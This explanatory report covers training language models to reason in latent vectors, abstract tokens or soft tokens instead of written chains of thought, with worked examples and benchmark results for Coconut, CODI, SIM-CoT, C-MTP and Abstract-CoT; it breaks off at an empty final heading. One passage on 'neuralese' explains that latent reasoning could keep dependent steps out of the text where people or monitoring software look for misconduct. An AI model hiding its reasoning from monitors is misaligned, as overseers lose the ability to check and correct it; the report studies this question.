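# Training language models to reason over latent concepts rather than tokens

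## How language models reason in words, and what can replace the words

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adding it to the passage. Most current models that solve problems in mathematics or programming write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits this written reasoning with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the previous two years. Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a model does not write out as ordinary text. It may take place in the model's internal vectors, in symbols with no ordinary meaning, or in repeated passes through the same layers.

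### From text to the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and sends the embeddings through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, and the feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. The list of numbers at a position after a layer is called a hidden state. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

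The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

The last step turns numbers back into text. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues write it as softmax(W·h), where h is the top layer's hidden state at the latest position (*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, 2024). The matrix W converts h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks one token, usually by sampling at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. That token becomes the newest input to the next forward pass. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text (Quanta Magazine, *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*).

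### Why writing the steps down helps

Take a school problem. A car goes from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes and returns at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes 4 hours. How far is B from A? With d for the distance in kilometres:

d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4  
d/60 + d/80 = 3.5  
7d/240 = 3.5  
d = 120

The check works out: 2 hours there, half an hour of rest, 1.5 hours back.

Each line depends on the one above it. A model that has to answer immediately must work through the whole chain in one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. Writing out the steps gives the model a new pass for every token. Once "3.5" is in the text, later passes receive it as input at the first layer and can use all the layers for the next step. A strong model may well solve this particular problem in one pass, but long enough problems require more layers than it has.

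Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) with T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of them (composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit) seem to require steps in sequence. On these tasks, shallow models succeeded with a chain of thought, while models without one either needed great depth or failed. The fourth task, modular addition, splits into parts that a model can compute in parallel, and its simplest case needed only one layer even without written steps.

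According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little power if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if that number grows in proportion to the input's length. These results describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting. Part of the argument also rests on conjectures in complexity theory that are widely believed but unproved.

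### What sampling throws away

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂(128,000) bits, or just under 17. The hidden state behind that choice has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each occupy 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation for a model with 2,560 numbers per state and gets a ratio of about 2,700 to one.

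*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, suggests that sampling a word may discard a spread of plausible next steps and real ambiguity about which of them is right. The car problem offers such a choice near its beginning. One solution sets up the equation in d. Another works out the average speed over both legs (about 68.6 km/h), multiplies it by 3.5 hours to get 240 km, and halves the result. A model might give the first word of one solution a probability of 0.6 and the first word of the other 0.4. After sampling, the text contains the chosen word but not the probabilities.

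A transformer does keep intermediate results from every earlier position in a cache, which later positions read through attention. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the layers above the one that produced a result can read it, so the result can't return to the bottom of the stack for more processing. The cache also omits the top layer's output. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom. A model with a useful half-finished result must therefore either write it out in tokens or repeat the work at the next position, using the text that led to it.

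The 65,536 bits measure storage, which is a poor guide to usable information because many tiny differences in the stored numbers don't affect what the later layers compute. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) count only the reliable bits in each dimension, and add that the contents may be noise or accidental correlations.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can recover from one vector. They froze the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per state, placed a single adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. The longest texts it reproduced with at least 99% of tokens correct were 1,568 tokens long. On passages from books, the vector removed about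 4,900 bits of the model's uncertainty about the text, or 7% of the vector's nominal storage. That is almost 290 times what one token can carry, but each text required a separate search for its vector, and an ordinary forward pass produces hidden states without such a search.

A token carries at most 17 bits, and most tokens carry less. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined chains of thought token by token and found that models produce most tokens with little uncertainty, such as the ends of words or the next piece of a formula. Only a minority are forks, where the reasoning could go several ways. At most positions, then, sampling a token discards little information, and the case for a channel that carries more information than a token is strongest at the forks.

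### Four replacements, and the word "concept"

Researchers have tried four main ways around the written step.

- A continuous thought is a hidden state that the model takes back as its next input, with no token chosen in between; the best-known system of this kind is Coconut, by Hao and colleagues.
- A soft token is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just computed, and it serves as the next input in place of one chosen token.
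- An abstract token is a new symbol with no ordinary meaning, which developers add to the vocabulary for the model to reason with.
- Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times within one forward pass, so that each token gets more computation before the model commits to it.

These methods relieve different constraints. Continuous thoughts and soft tokens let the model pass more information back to its bottom layer. Abstract tokens barely increase that amount, because the model still picks one symbol from a list, and doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per symbol. But one abstract token can stand for a long stretch of text, and the usual training methods still apply. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) argues for converting hidden states into discrete symbols on these grounds. Recurrent depth lengthens the computation between one token and the next without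 changing how much information each token carries back. In an example from Quanta Magazine, an eight-layer model runs its middle four layers 25 times, which gives it an effective depth of 104 layers.

Many of these papers describe reasoning over "concepts", but they use the word differently. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a "concept token" as the list of probabilities for the next token. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) calls this list a soft token, whereas this report uses "soft token" for the averaged embedding that results from the list. In the Large Concept Models that *The Future of AI* (2025) reviews, a concept is a fixed-size vector that encodes a sentence or phrase. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses the word for entries in a learned vocabulary of discrete codes. None of these definitions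 requires a vector or code to match an idea a person would recognise, such as "driving time without the rest", so experiments are needed to find out whether one does.

### How models learn to reason

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect worked solutions and adjust the model's weights so that each token in a solution becomes more probable given the tokens before it. A model trained on thousands of solutions like the one above tends to produce similar lines for a new problem.

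Distillation trains a model on solutions written by another model, usually a stronger one. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, and reported that they did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Distillation matters for latent reasoning because a teacher model can supply written solutions that the student learns to represent in another form.

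In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result against a known answer or a set of tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and correct formatting, with no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and some mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which shows that rewarding correct answers does not ensure readable reasoning. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

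DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes G answers, the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer i receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers the car problem four times, with 120, 137, 122.5 and 120 km. The second attempt forgot to subtract the rest. The third averaged the two speeds to 70 km/h, which is wrong because the car spends longer on the slower leg. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rule that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1.

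Training then makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more probable and those of the other two less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so training makes any correct steps in the second answer less probable along with its mistake.

The method avoids training a second network to estimate how good each attempt is, but if all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, a single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9. The update also requires the probability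 of each step, which is available for a sampled token but not for a continuous thought in its basic form.

Latent reasoning has an advantage in training because gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights, can flow back from each continuous thought to the one before it. Training can therefore shape each thought to be useful to the next, whether or not it resembles language. In ordinary models, sampling a token stops gradients from flowing back from one forward pass to the previous one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) identifies this break as worth keeping if people are to understand the reasoning steps.

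### Two hopes and a worry

One hope is that latent reasoning will be faster and use less computation. Written chains can reach tens of thousands of tokens, and the delay grows in proportion, whereas latent methods typically use around ten latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). Many written tokens also contribute little to the reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space* that most of them serve the coherence of the text. An ordinary model still uses a forward pass for "therefore", just as it does for "7d/240". But a continuous thought also takes a forward pass, so it saves computation only if the model needs fewer thoughts than it would have needed tokens. Recurrent depth also increases the computation per token.

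The other hope is that continuous thoughts will make search better. A written chain of thought commits to one next step at a time. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once and drop the bad ones later, much as a breadth-first search explores all branches of a tree level by level. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more cautious. He told Quanta Magazine that models have learned human patterns of reasoning from text, and that a continuous space may open up many unhelpful possibilities.

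The worry about latent reasoning is that nobody will be able to read it. A standard transformer can carry results from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through tokens, which proponents of latent reasoning see as a defect. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, because of this limit, a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to appear at least partly in the text, where people or monitoring software can look for signs of misconduct. A model that could carry those steps in vectors would not have to write them down. Such reasoning is informally called neuralese. It became a public controversy in September 2026, when, as Hashim recounts, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's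 computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which implies that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning.

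## Training continuous thoughts from written reasoning

Fine-tuning can compare a written chain of thought with a reference solution token by token, but there are no reference solutions for continuous thoughts. Developers could train a model only on final answers and rely on gradient descent to find useful vectors, but when Hao and colleagues trained their Coconut model this way, it solved 14.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems, slightly less than the 16.5% solved by a model that answers immediately. More successful methods use written solutions to guide training, then remove them before training ends.

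### Forerunners: deleting the written steps

Before continuous thoughts were introduced, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a system on written steps but had it answer without writing any. They first fine-tuned a teacher model to write out its steps. A second network, the emulator, then learned to predict a selection of the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, one vector per layer, and a student model learned to answer from those vectors. The work that the teacher had spread over many tokens now had to happen inside the layers. Trained this way, GPT-2 Medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time, compared with 2% after training on answers alone.

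Copying hidden states is difficult when a problem has more than one valid solution. For example, a solution to a problem about 30 history books and 25 literature books can start with 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two hidden states, which belongs to neither solution. Deng and colleagues avoided this by having the emulator choose among several candidate vectors.

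The same project produced the training data for most of the experiments below. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has only about 7,000 training examples. The team had GPT-4 write roughly 400,000 more. In the cleaned set, GSM8K-Aug, each solution contains only arithmetic.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced Stepwise Internalization, which does not use the emulator. Training starts with a model that writes every step. Each pass through the data removes a few more tokens from the beginning of the written solution and trains the model on the remaining text, until only the answer is left. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, and it answered about 11 times as fast as when it wrote the steps. On GSM8K, it scored 30%, compared with 41% when it wrote the steps and 13% when it was trained on answers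 alone.

Deleting from the end of the solution instead worked much worse. The team suspects this is because a model can work out early steps at the question's many positions, while late steps depend on the early ones, so the model would have to compute them in the few positions just before the answer.

### How Coconut works

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", borrows this schedule and puts continuous thoughts where the deleted text used to be. When the finished model runs:

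1. The program places a special marker after the question, which opens latent mode.
2. The model processes the question and the marker. Its top-layer hidden state at the marker becomes the next input embedding.
3. The hidden state at that new position becomes the next input, and so on for a fixed number of thoughts.
4. The program inserts a closing marker, and the model goes back to writing ordinary tokens.

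As an equation, the k-th thought is

z_k = H(e(x₁), …, e(x_T), e(open), z₁, …, z_{k−1})

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the question, e gives a token's embedding, "open" is the opening marker, and H is the top-layer hidden state at the last position. For z₁ the list simply ends at the marker. The hidden state has already been through the model's final normalisation step, which keeps its numbers from being too large to serve as an input. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop thinking. It did about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they kept the fixed number.

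Training goes through stages. Suppose a written solution has steps S₁ to S_N and answer y. At stage k, the first k steps disappear and c·k continuous thoughts take their place, where c is the number of thoughts per step. The loss covers only the text that remains:

L_k = −log P(S_{k+1}, …, S_N, y | x, z₁, …, z_{ck})

Neither the question nor the thoughts contribute a term of their own.

The car problem, in the bare style of GSM8K-Aug, has three steps:

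S₁: 4 − 0.5 = 3.5  
S₂: 1/60 + 1/80 = 7/240  
S₃: 3.5 ÷ (7/240) = 120

With two thoughts per step, the setting for GSM8K, the curriculum looks like this:

| Stage | Latent thoughts | Text the model learns to predict | Forward passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | S₁, S₂, S₃, answer | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | S₂, S₃, answer | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | S₃, answer | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | answer | 7 |

Stage 1 removes the line that computed 3.5, but the model still has to predict the "3.5" at the start of S₃. Gradients from that prediction flow back into the two thoughts and push them towards encoding the number. But the model could also recompute 4 − 0.5 from the question when it reaches S₃, and the loss would be just as low. The formula doesn't require a thought to match the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues count this as a strength, since the model may find a better representation than the human one, but it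 also allows the model to hardly use its thoughts.

Because some solutions in GSM8K-Aug have more than three steps, the team added a last stage that kept six thoughts and deleted the remaining written steps.

They also reset the optimizer, which updates the weights, at every change of stage. Its running averages of past gradients are out of date once the task changes. Chen and colleagues later found that gradients rose sharply at each new stage as the model adapted to its new thoughts, but that without resets the old averages damped them.

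The last column of the table shows the main practical drawback. In ordinary fine-tuning, the whole solution is known in advance, so a single forward pass can compute the predictions at every position in parallel. With continuous thoughts, the input for z₂ is z₁, which exists only after the model has run through all its layers. Training with n thoughts therefore needs n passes to produce them and one more to compute the loss on the text. Caching avoids reprocessing the question each time, but the passes still have to run one after another.

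### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 with GSM8K, ProntoQA and their own dataset, ProsQA. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from given statements. In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a network of such statements with many dead ends. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
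| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, Coconut doubled the score of the answer-only model but scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning. It used about 8 tokens and continuous thoughts combined per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by nearly 20 points, which Hao and colleagues attribute to its ability to consider several reasoning paths at once.

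The bottom two rows make that explanation doubtful. A pause token gives the model an extra position to compute in, but because it is the same learned symbol every time, it carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. On ProsQA, pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts, and so did deleting the steps without replacing them. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the curriculum. GSM8K is the dataset where feeding hidden states back clearly helped, by 10 points over pause tokens.

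These results held up when *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) retrained the models on GPT-2 before running causal tests on them. Coconut scored 35.7% on GSM8K and 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 26.4% and 95.4% for the version with pause tokens. The GSM8K scores were low for a language model even when Coconut appeared in December 2024, as GPT-4 had already reached 91% with written reasoning.

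### CODI: matching one hidden state

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with a single round of self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. As teacher, the model is given the question and trained to write the steps and the answer. As student, it is given the question, produces six continuous thoughts and is trained to write only the answer. In both cases, the words "The answer is:" come before the answer, and training also pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's.

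The combined loss is

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD

L_teacher is the usual next-token loss on the written steps and answer, L_student is the same loss on the answer after the thoughts, and α, β and γ are weights. The third term does the distillation:

L_KD = (1/M) · Σ_l | sg[h_teacher^l] − h_student^l |

The sum runs over the model's M layers, and h^l is the hidden state at the colon after layer l. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the teacher's state fixed, so the student's state moves towards the teacher's and not the other way round.

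Shen and colleagues chose the colon because by then the teacher has read the whole written solution and is about to answer, so its hidden state should contain whatever the solution contributed. In their supporting derivation, the written steps add a separate term to the hidden state at the colon, and the student could learn to reproduce that term. The derivation leaves out the softmax in attention, so it motivates the method but doesn't prove that it must work.

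In the car problem, the teacher's input would include S₁ and S₂ but not S₃, because S₃ already contains 120 and the teacher could copy it instead of combining 3.5 with 7/240. When Shen and colleagues left the last step in, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

CODI's 43.7% compares with 44.1% for written reasoning and 19.1% for answers alone, and it took 0.06 seconds per problem, against 0.17 for written reasoning. On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, CODI fell further behind written reasoning, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%, while answers alone scored 30.9%. In the GPT-2 replication by Aswal and colleagues, CODI again matched written reasoning on GSM8K (41.8% against 41.9%). On ProsQA it scored 80.0%, about the same as written reasoning and far below Coconut. CODI feeds its hidden states back much as Coconut does but has no staged curriculum, which again suggests that Coconut's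 ProsQA score came from the curriculum.

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the matching term, accuracy dropped to 24.5%, even though the model could still write good solutions, because it had learned written and latent reasoning as separate skills. With a separate teacher, trained beforehand and frozen, accuracy was 27.1%, but it recovered to 42.2% when the student was also trained to write out steps. Sharing weights between teacher and student therefore seems to matter less than having the student learn written reasoning alongside latent reasoning.

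### Forgetting, shortcuts and collapse

The CODI paper attributes Coconut's weakness to forgetting. If a model loses part of what it learned at one stage, the loss carries into the next, and by the final stage no written steps remain to correct it. The Stepwise Internalization experiments show that staged training can be fragile. In one run on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero partway through and then recovered. It did not recover when Deng and colleagues stopped resetting the optimizer, or when they left out removal smoothing, which makes the change between stages less abrupt by deleting more tokens than the schedule requires about 2% of the time. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. On nine-digit multiplication, two runs differed only in their random seed, and one succeeded while the other failed.

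Stepwise Internalization requires more deletions when the written solutions are longer. Shen and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 on a version of GSM8K-Aug that keeps the solutions in full sentences. The model reached 3.2% accuracy, well below the 19.1% it reached when trained on answers alone.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with six latent steps, supervising only the answer, and measured the gradient that reached each step. The first step received most of it and the other five very little. The validation loss fell at first, then levelled off and rose again. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the model came to depend on the earliest positions and left the rest unused. Shen and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem in CODI, that the first thought would be poorly trained because it is furthest from the answer.

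Thoughts can also collapse into near-copies of one another. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of latents in Coconut. Accuracy generally improved from one latent to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. (They give Coconut's default as three, which matches its number of stages rather than its six vectors, so they may be counting differently from Hao and colleagues.) In the failed model, the latents had moved closer together and further from the region where ordinary token embeddings lie. When the team converted them into their most likely tokens, they found mostly numbers, without the plus and minus signs needed to combine them.

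Cosine similarity can check for this, since a value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. *VITAL* (2026) applies it to a model that reasons about medical images and text. When the model was trained with the task loss alone, every pair of latent states had a similarity above 0.97. Adding two training signals, one tied to the written reasoning and one to the image, lowered the similarity between the first and fourth states to 0.776.

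Wei and colleagues prevented the collapse with a second model, a decoder, which has to write out each step from the matching thought alone:

L_step = −Σ_k log P_decoder(S_k | z_k)

In the car problem, the decoder would have to produce "4 − 0.5 = 3.5" from z₁ without seeing the question. The vector therefore has to contain that information, whereas in plain Coconut the model could satisfy the loss by recomputing the step later. Developers remove the decoder after training, so it adds no computation when the model is used. On GPT-2, training with the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% for written reasoning in the same experiments. CODI gained much less, from 42.0% to 42.6%. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation for Coconut's deficit, since better supervision of each thought removes the deficit.

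Chen and colleagues compared two ways of tying a continuous thought to its written step. Training the thought to be close to an encoded version of the step tended to compress the thoughts into a smaller space and lose information. Requiring only that a decoder could recover the text from the thought preserved more information. Even when a decoder can recover a step, the model may not rely on it, and only causal interventions can establish whether it does.

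### How many thoughts, and how large a model

Adding continuous thoughts helps up to a point, which depends on the supervision as well as on the problems. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut improved on GSM8K as they raised the number of thoughts per step from zero to one to two. Shen and colleagues varied the total number of thoughts and found that both Coconut and CODI peaked at six, which they link to the typical number of steps in the data. Beyond six, the longer chain made training harder and added little that the model could use. However, Wei and colleagues report that with their decoder, training stayed stable and accuracy kept rising with 8 or 16 thoughts.

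These methods have had mixed results on larger models. Stepwise Internalization brought Mistral 7B to 51% on GSM8K, against 68% with written steps and 38% without. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 31%, barely above its 28% from answers alone and far below its 74% with written steps. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same method scored 19.0%, below the 30.9% from answers alone. CODI kept 99% of the accuracy of written reasoning on GPT-2 but only 90% on Llama-3.2-1B. Written reasoning is evidently easier to match on a weak model than on a better one. Wei and colleagues still improved on CODI by 3.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so the approach can be trained at that size.

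### When the written solutions get longer

Bare arithmetic is easy to compress. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) studied training on solutions that look more like the ones language models actually write. They distinguish indirect from direct supervision. Coconut and CODI use indirect supervision, which lets the thoughts take any form as long as they lead to the right text or hidden state later. Direct supervision builds each latent thought from the written solution.

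Their own direct method, C-MTP, cuts the solution into groups of s tokens and averages the embeddings in each group:

z_i = (1/s) · Σ_j e(c_{i,j})

where c_{i,1} to c_{i,s} are the tokens of group i. When it runs, the model predicts all s tokens of the next group at once, averages their embeddings and takes the result as its next input. These latents are averages of words, unlike Coconut's hidden states. Because they come straight from the text, training knows them all in advance and needs only one forward pass. In small batches of short sequences, a training step took 161 milliseconds, against 640 for CODI with six thoughts. With large batches of longer sequences the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.2.

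The table below shows accuracies, in per cent, for Llama-3.2-1B. The first three rows are averages over four sets of arithmetic word problems, and the last is for MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. C-MTP uses groups of two tokens. CODI uses six thoughts in the first two rows and ten, its best setting, in the others.

| Training solutions | Average tokens | Written reasoning | CODI | C-MTP |
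|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | 21 | 48.0 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| A sentence for each step | 56 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 37.7 |
| The model's own solutions | 134 | 37.8 | 26.0 | 31.2 |
| The model's own solutions to MATH | 243 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

With bare arithmetic, both methods stay within about a tenth of the accuracy of written reasoning. With sentences, CODI does better than C-MTP because it can leave out the filler words, while C-MTP has to predict them all. In the third row, CODI loses nearly a third of the accuracy of written reasoning, and on MATH it loses more than half. More thoughts did not help, as CODI did worse on MATH with 20 than with 10. Another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored about 53% on MATH with written reasoning and at most 14.5% with either latent method. The step decoder from SIM-CoT did not help either. With sentences in the training data, it scored 44.4% on GSM8K,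 compared with 47.8% for plain CODI.

The MATH row combines several difficulties. The problems are harder, the solutions are longer, and Yerram and colleagues had only 3,587 training examples for Llama, because they kept only problems the model had already solved. The third row is better evidence that length itself is a problem, because its training set has more than 200,000 examples, all grade-school problems the model can solve.

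When C-MTP was given the correct groups of tokens for an entire solution and had to produce only the answer, it got between 88% and 94% right, depending on the size of the groups, so averaging the embeddings loses little. More errors arise when the model has to predict the groups itself. In one case, predicting two tokens at once led it to write "3*3=99", with an extra digit, and any steps after such an error build on a wrong number.

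Yerram and colleagues also question how much results on GSM8K-Aug can show. More than half of its problems reduce to 100 templates, such as "multiply two numbers, then multiply by a third". They trained models with both methods on some templates and tested them on others. On three-step problems, CODI's accuracy fell from 41.9% on familiar templates to 27.1% on new ones, and C-MTP's fell from 56.5% to 42.9%. They conclude that CODI's sequential training overfits to the templates it has seen. The two drops are almost the same size, however, so the evidence that CODI generalises worse is less clear than the evidence that C-MTP learned better from these smaller training sets.

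Latent training can work even when the written solutions are long. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, written solutions averaged 79 tokens, and CODI with six continuous thoughts scored 77.1%, compared with 74.4% for written reasoning. A question about where to put a used glass depends on a few associations, so a model can discard most of the words in the solution, but it can discard far fewer of the tokens in a long calculation.

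## Replacing sentences with abstract tokens or mixtures of words

In its basic form, a continuous thought has no probability for reinforcement learning to adjust, and a model can't use one without being trained to. Abstract tokens do have probabilities, because the model samples them as it samples words. At least some models can use soft tokens without this training, because soft tokens are averages of embeddings the model has already learned.

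### Extra positions without meaning

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used the pause tokens that later served as a control for Coconut. It added one new symbol to a model's vocabulary, placed copies of it after the question and ignored the model's output until the last copy had been processed. A model that has read K tokens normally has K hidden states per layer to draw on when it starts its answer, and with M pause tokens it has K + M. The extra positions can combine parts of the question in new ways, but the number of layers stays the same.

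The team pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text that contained pauses at random positions, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. It beat a model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. Its share of exact answers on SQuAD, a reading test, was 18 points higher, but its accuracy on GSM8K was only 8.5%, compared with 7.5%. When pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the GSM8K score fell.

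Ordinary full stops can serve the same purpose. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained a four-layer model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list (0,1), (1,0), (7,3), (2,7), the last three items add up to (10,10), which counts as (0,0), so the answer is yes. With a row of full stops before its answer, the model was always right. Without them, its accuracy on long lists was low even after five times as many training steps.

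Each dot can add up one pair of items in one layer, and the next layer can check for a third item that completes the sum. The pairs are independent, so the dots can work in parallel. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that listed the same pair sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use them. Dots add parallel computation but no sequential steps, so they can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests in which two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

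### Training a vocabulary for reasoning

In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research gave the model 64 abstract tokens to choose from instead of one. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract-CoT), gives the tokens names such as A, F and BB, and adds two markers that open and close the reasoning. In their example, the model solves the car problem by writing 13 tokens (C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F) and then "120 km".

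The new symbols start with random embeddings, so at first they are useless to the model. A warm-up of three rounds, each with two phases, changes that. In the first phase, each training text contains the question, the written reasoning, a run of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. A mask controls which earlier positions each part can attend to:

| Part of the text | Question | Written reasoning | Abstract tokens |
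|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract tokens | visible | visible | earlier ones visible |
| Answer | visible | hidden | visible |

The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer only through the hidden states at the abstract positions, and training teaches the model to store useful information there. In the first round, the symbols are random, and each written step gets at least one symbol and at most half as many symbols as it has tokens. In later rounds, the model chooses the symbols itself, with access to the written reasoning.

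On its own, this phase would teach the model to depend on a written solution that it won't have later. In the car problem, a hidden state could pick up "3.5" by attending to the line that computes it, but the symbol at that position can't pass the number on so easily, because a choice among 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits. The second phase, self-distillation, therefore removes the written reasoning. The model generates symbols from the question alone, and fine-tuning then trains it to produce those symbols followed by the correct answer. Training alternates between the two phases, so that the model first learns to use the abstract positions and then learns to fill them without the written solution.

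Whenever the model generates abstract tokens, constrained decoding keeps it from writing words. If A is the set of 64 symbols plus the closing marker, the program replaces the model's probability P(a) for each member a of that set with

P(a) / Σ_{u in A} P(u)

and sets the probability of every other token to zero. Suppose the model gives 2% to symbol C, 1% to symbol F, 1% to the closing marker and the rest to ordinary words. The restricted probabilities are then 50%, 25% and 25%. After at most 128 symbols the program inserts the closing marker, and the model writes its answer without restrictions.

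The last stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each question, the model samples several sequences of symbols, each followed by an answer. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. Because the judge is a model, the method also works on questions whose answers a program can't check. GRPO then adjusts the probabilities of both the symbols and the words of the answer, with the warmed-up model as the reference copy. The judge's criteria don't cover the symbols, so the model can use them in any way that leads to better answers.

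### What Abstract-CoT gains

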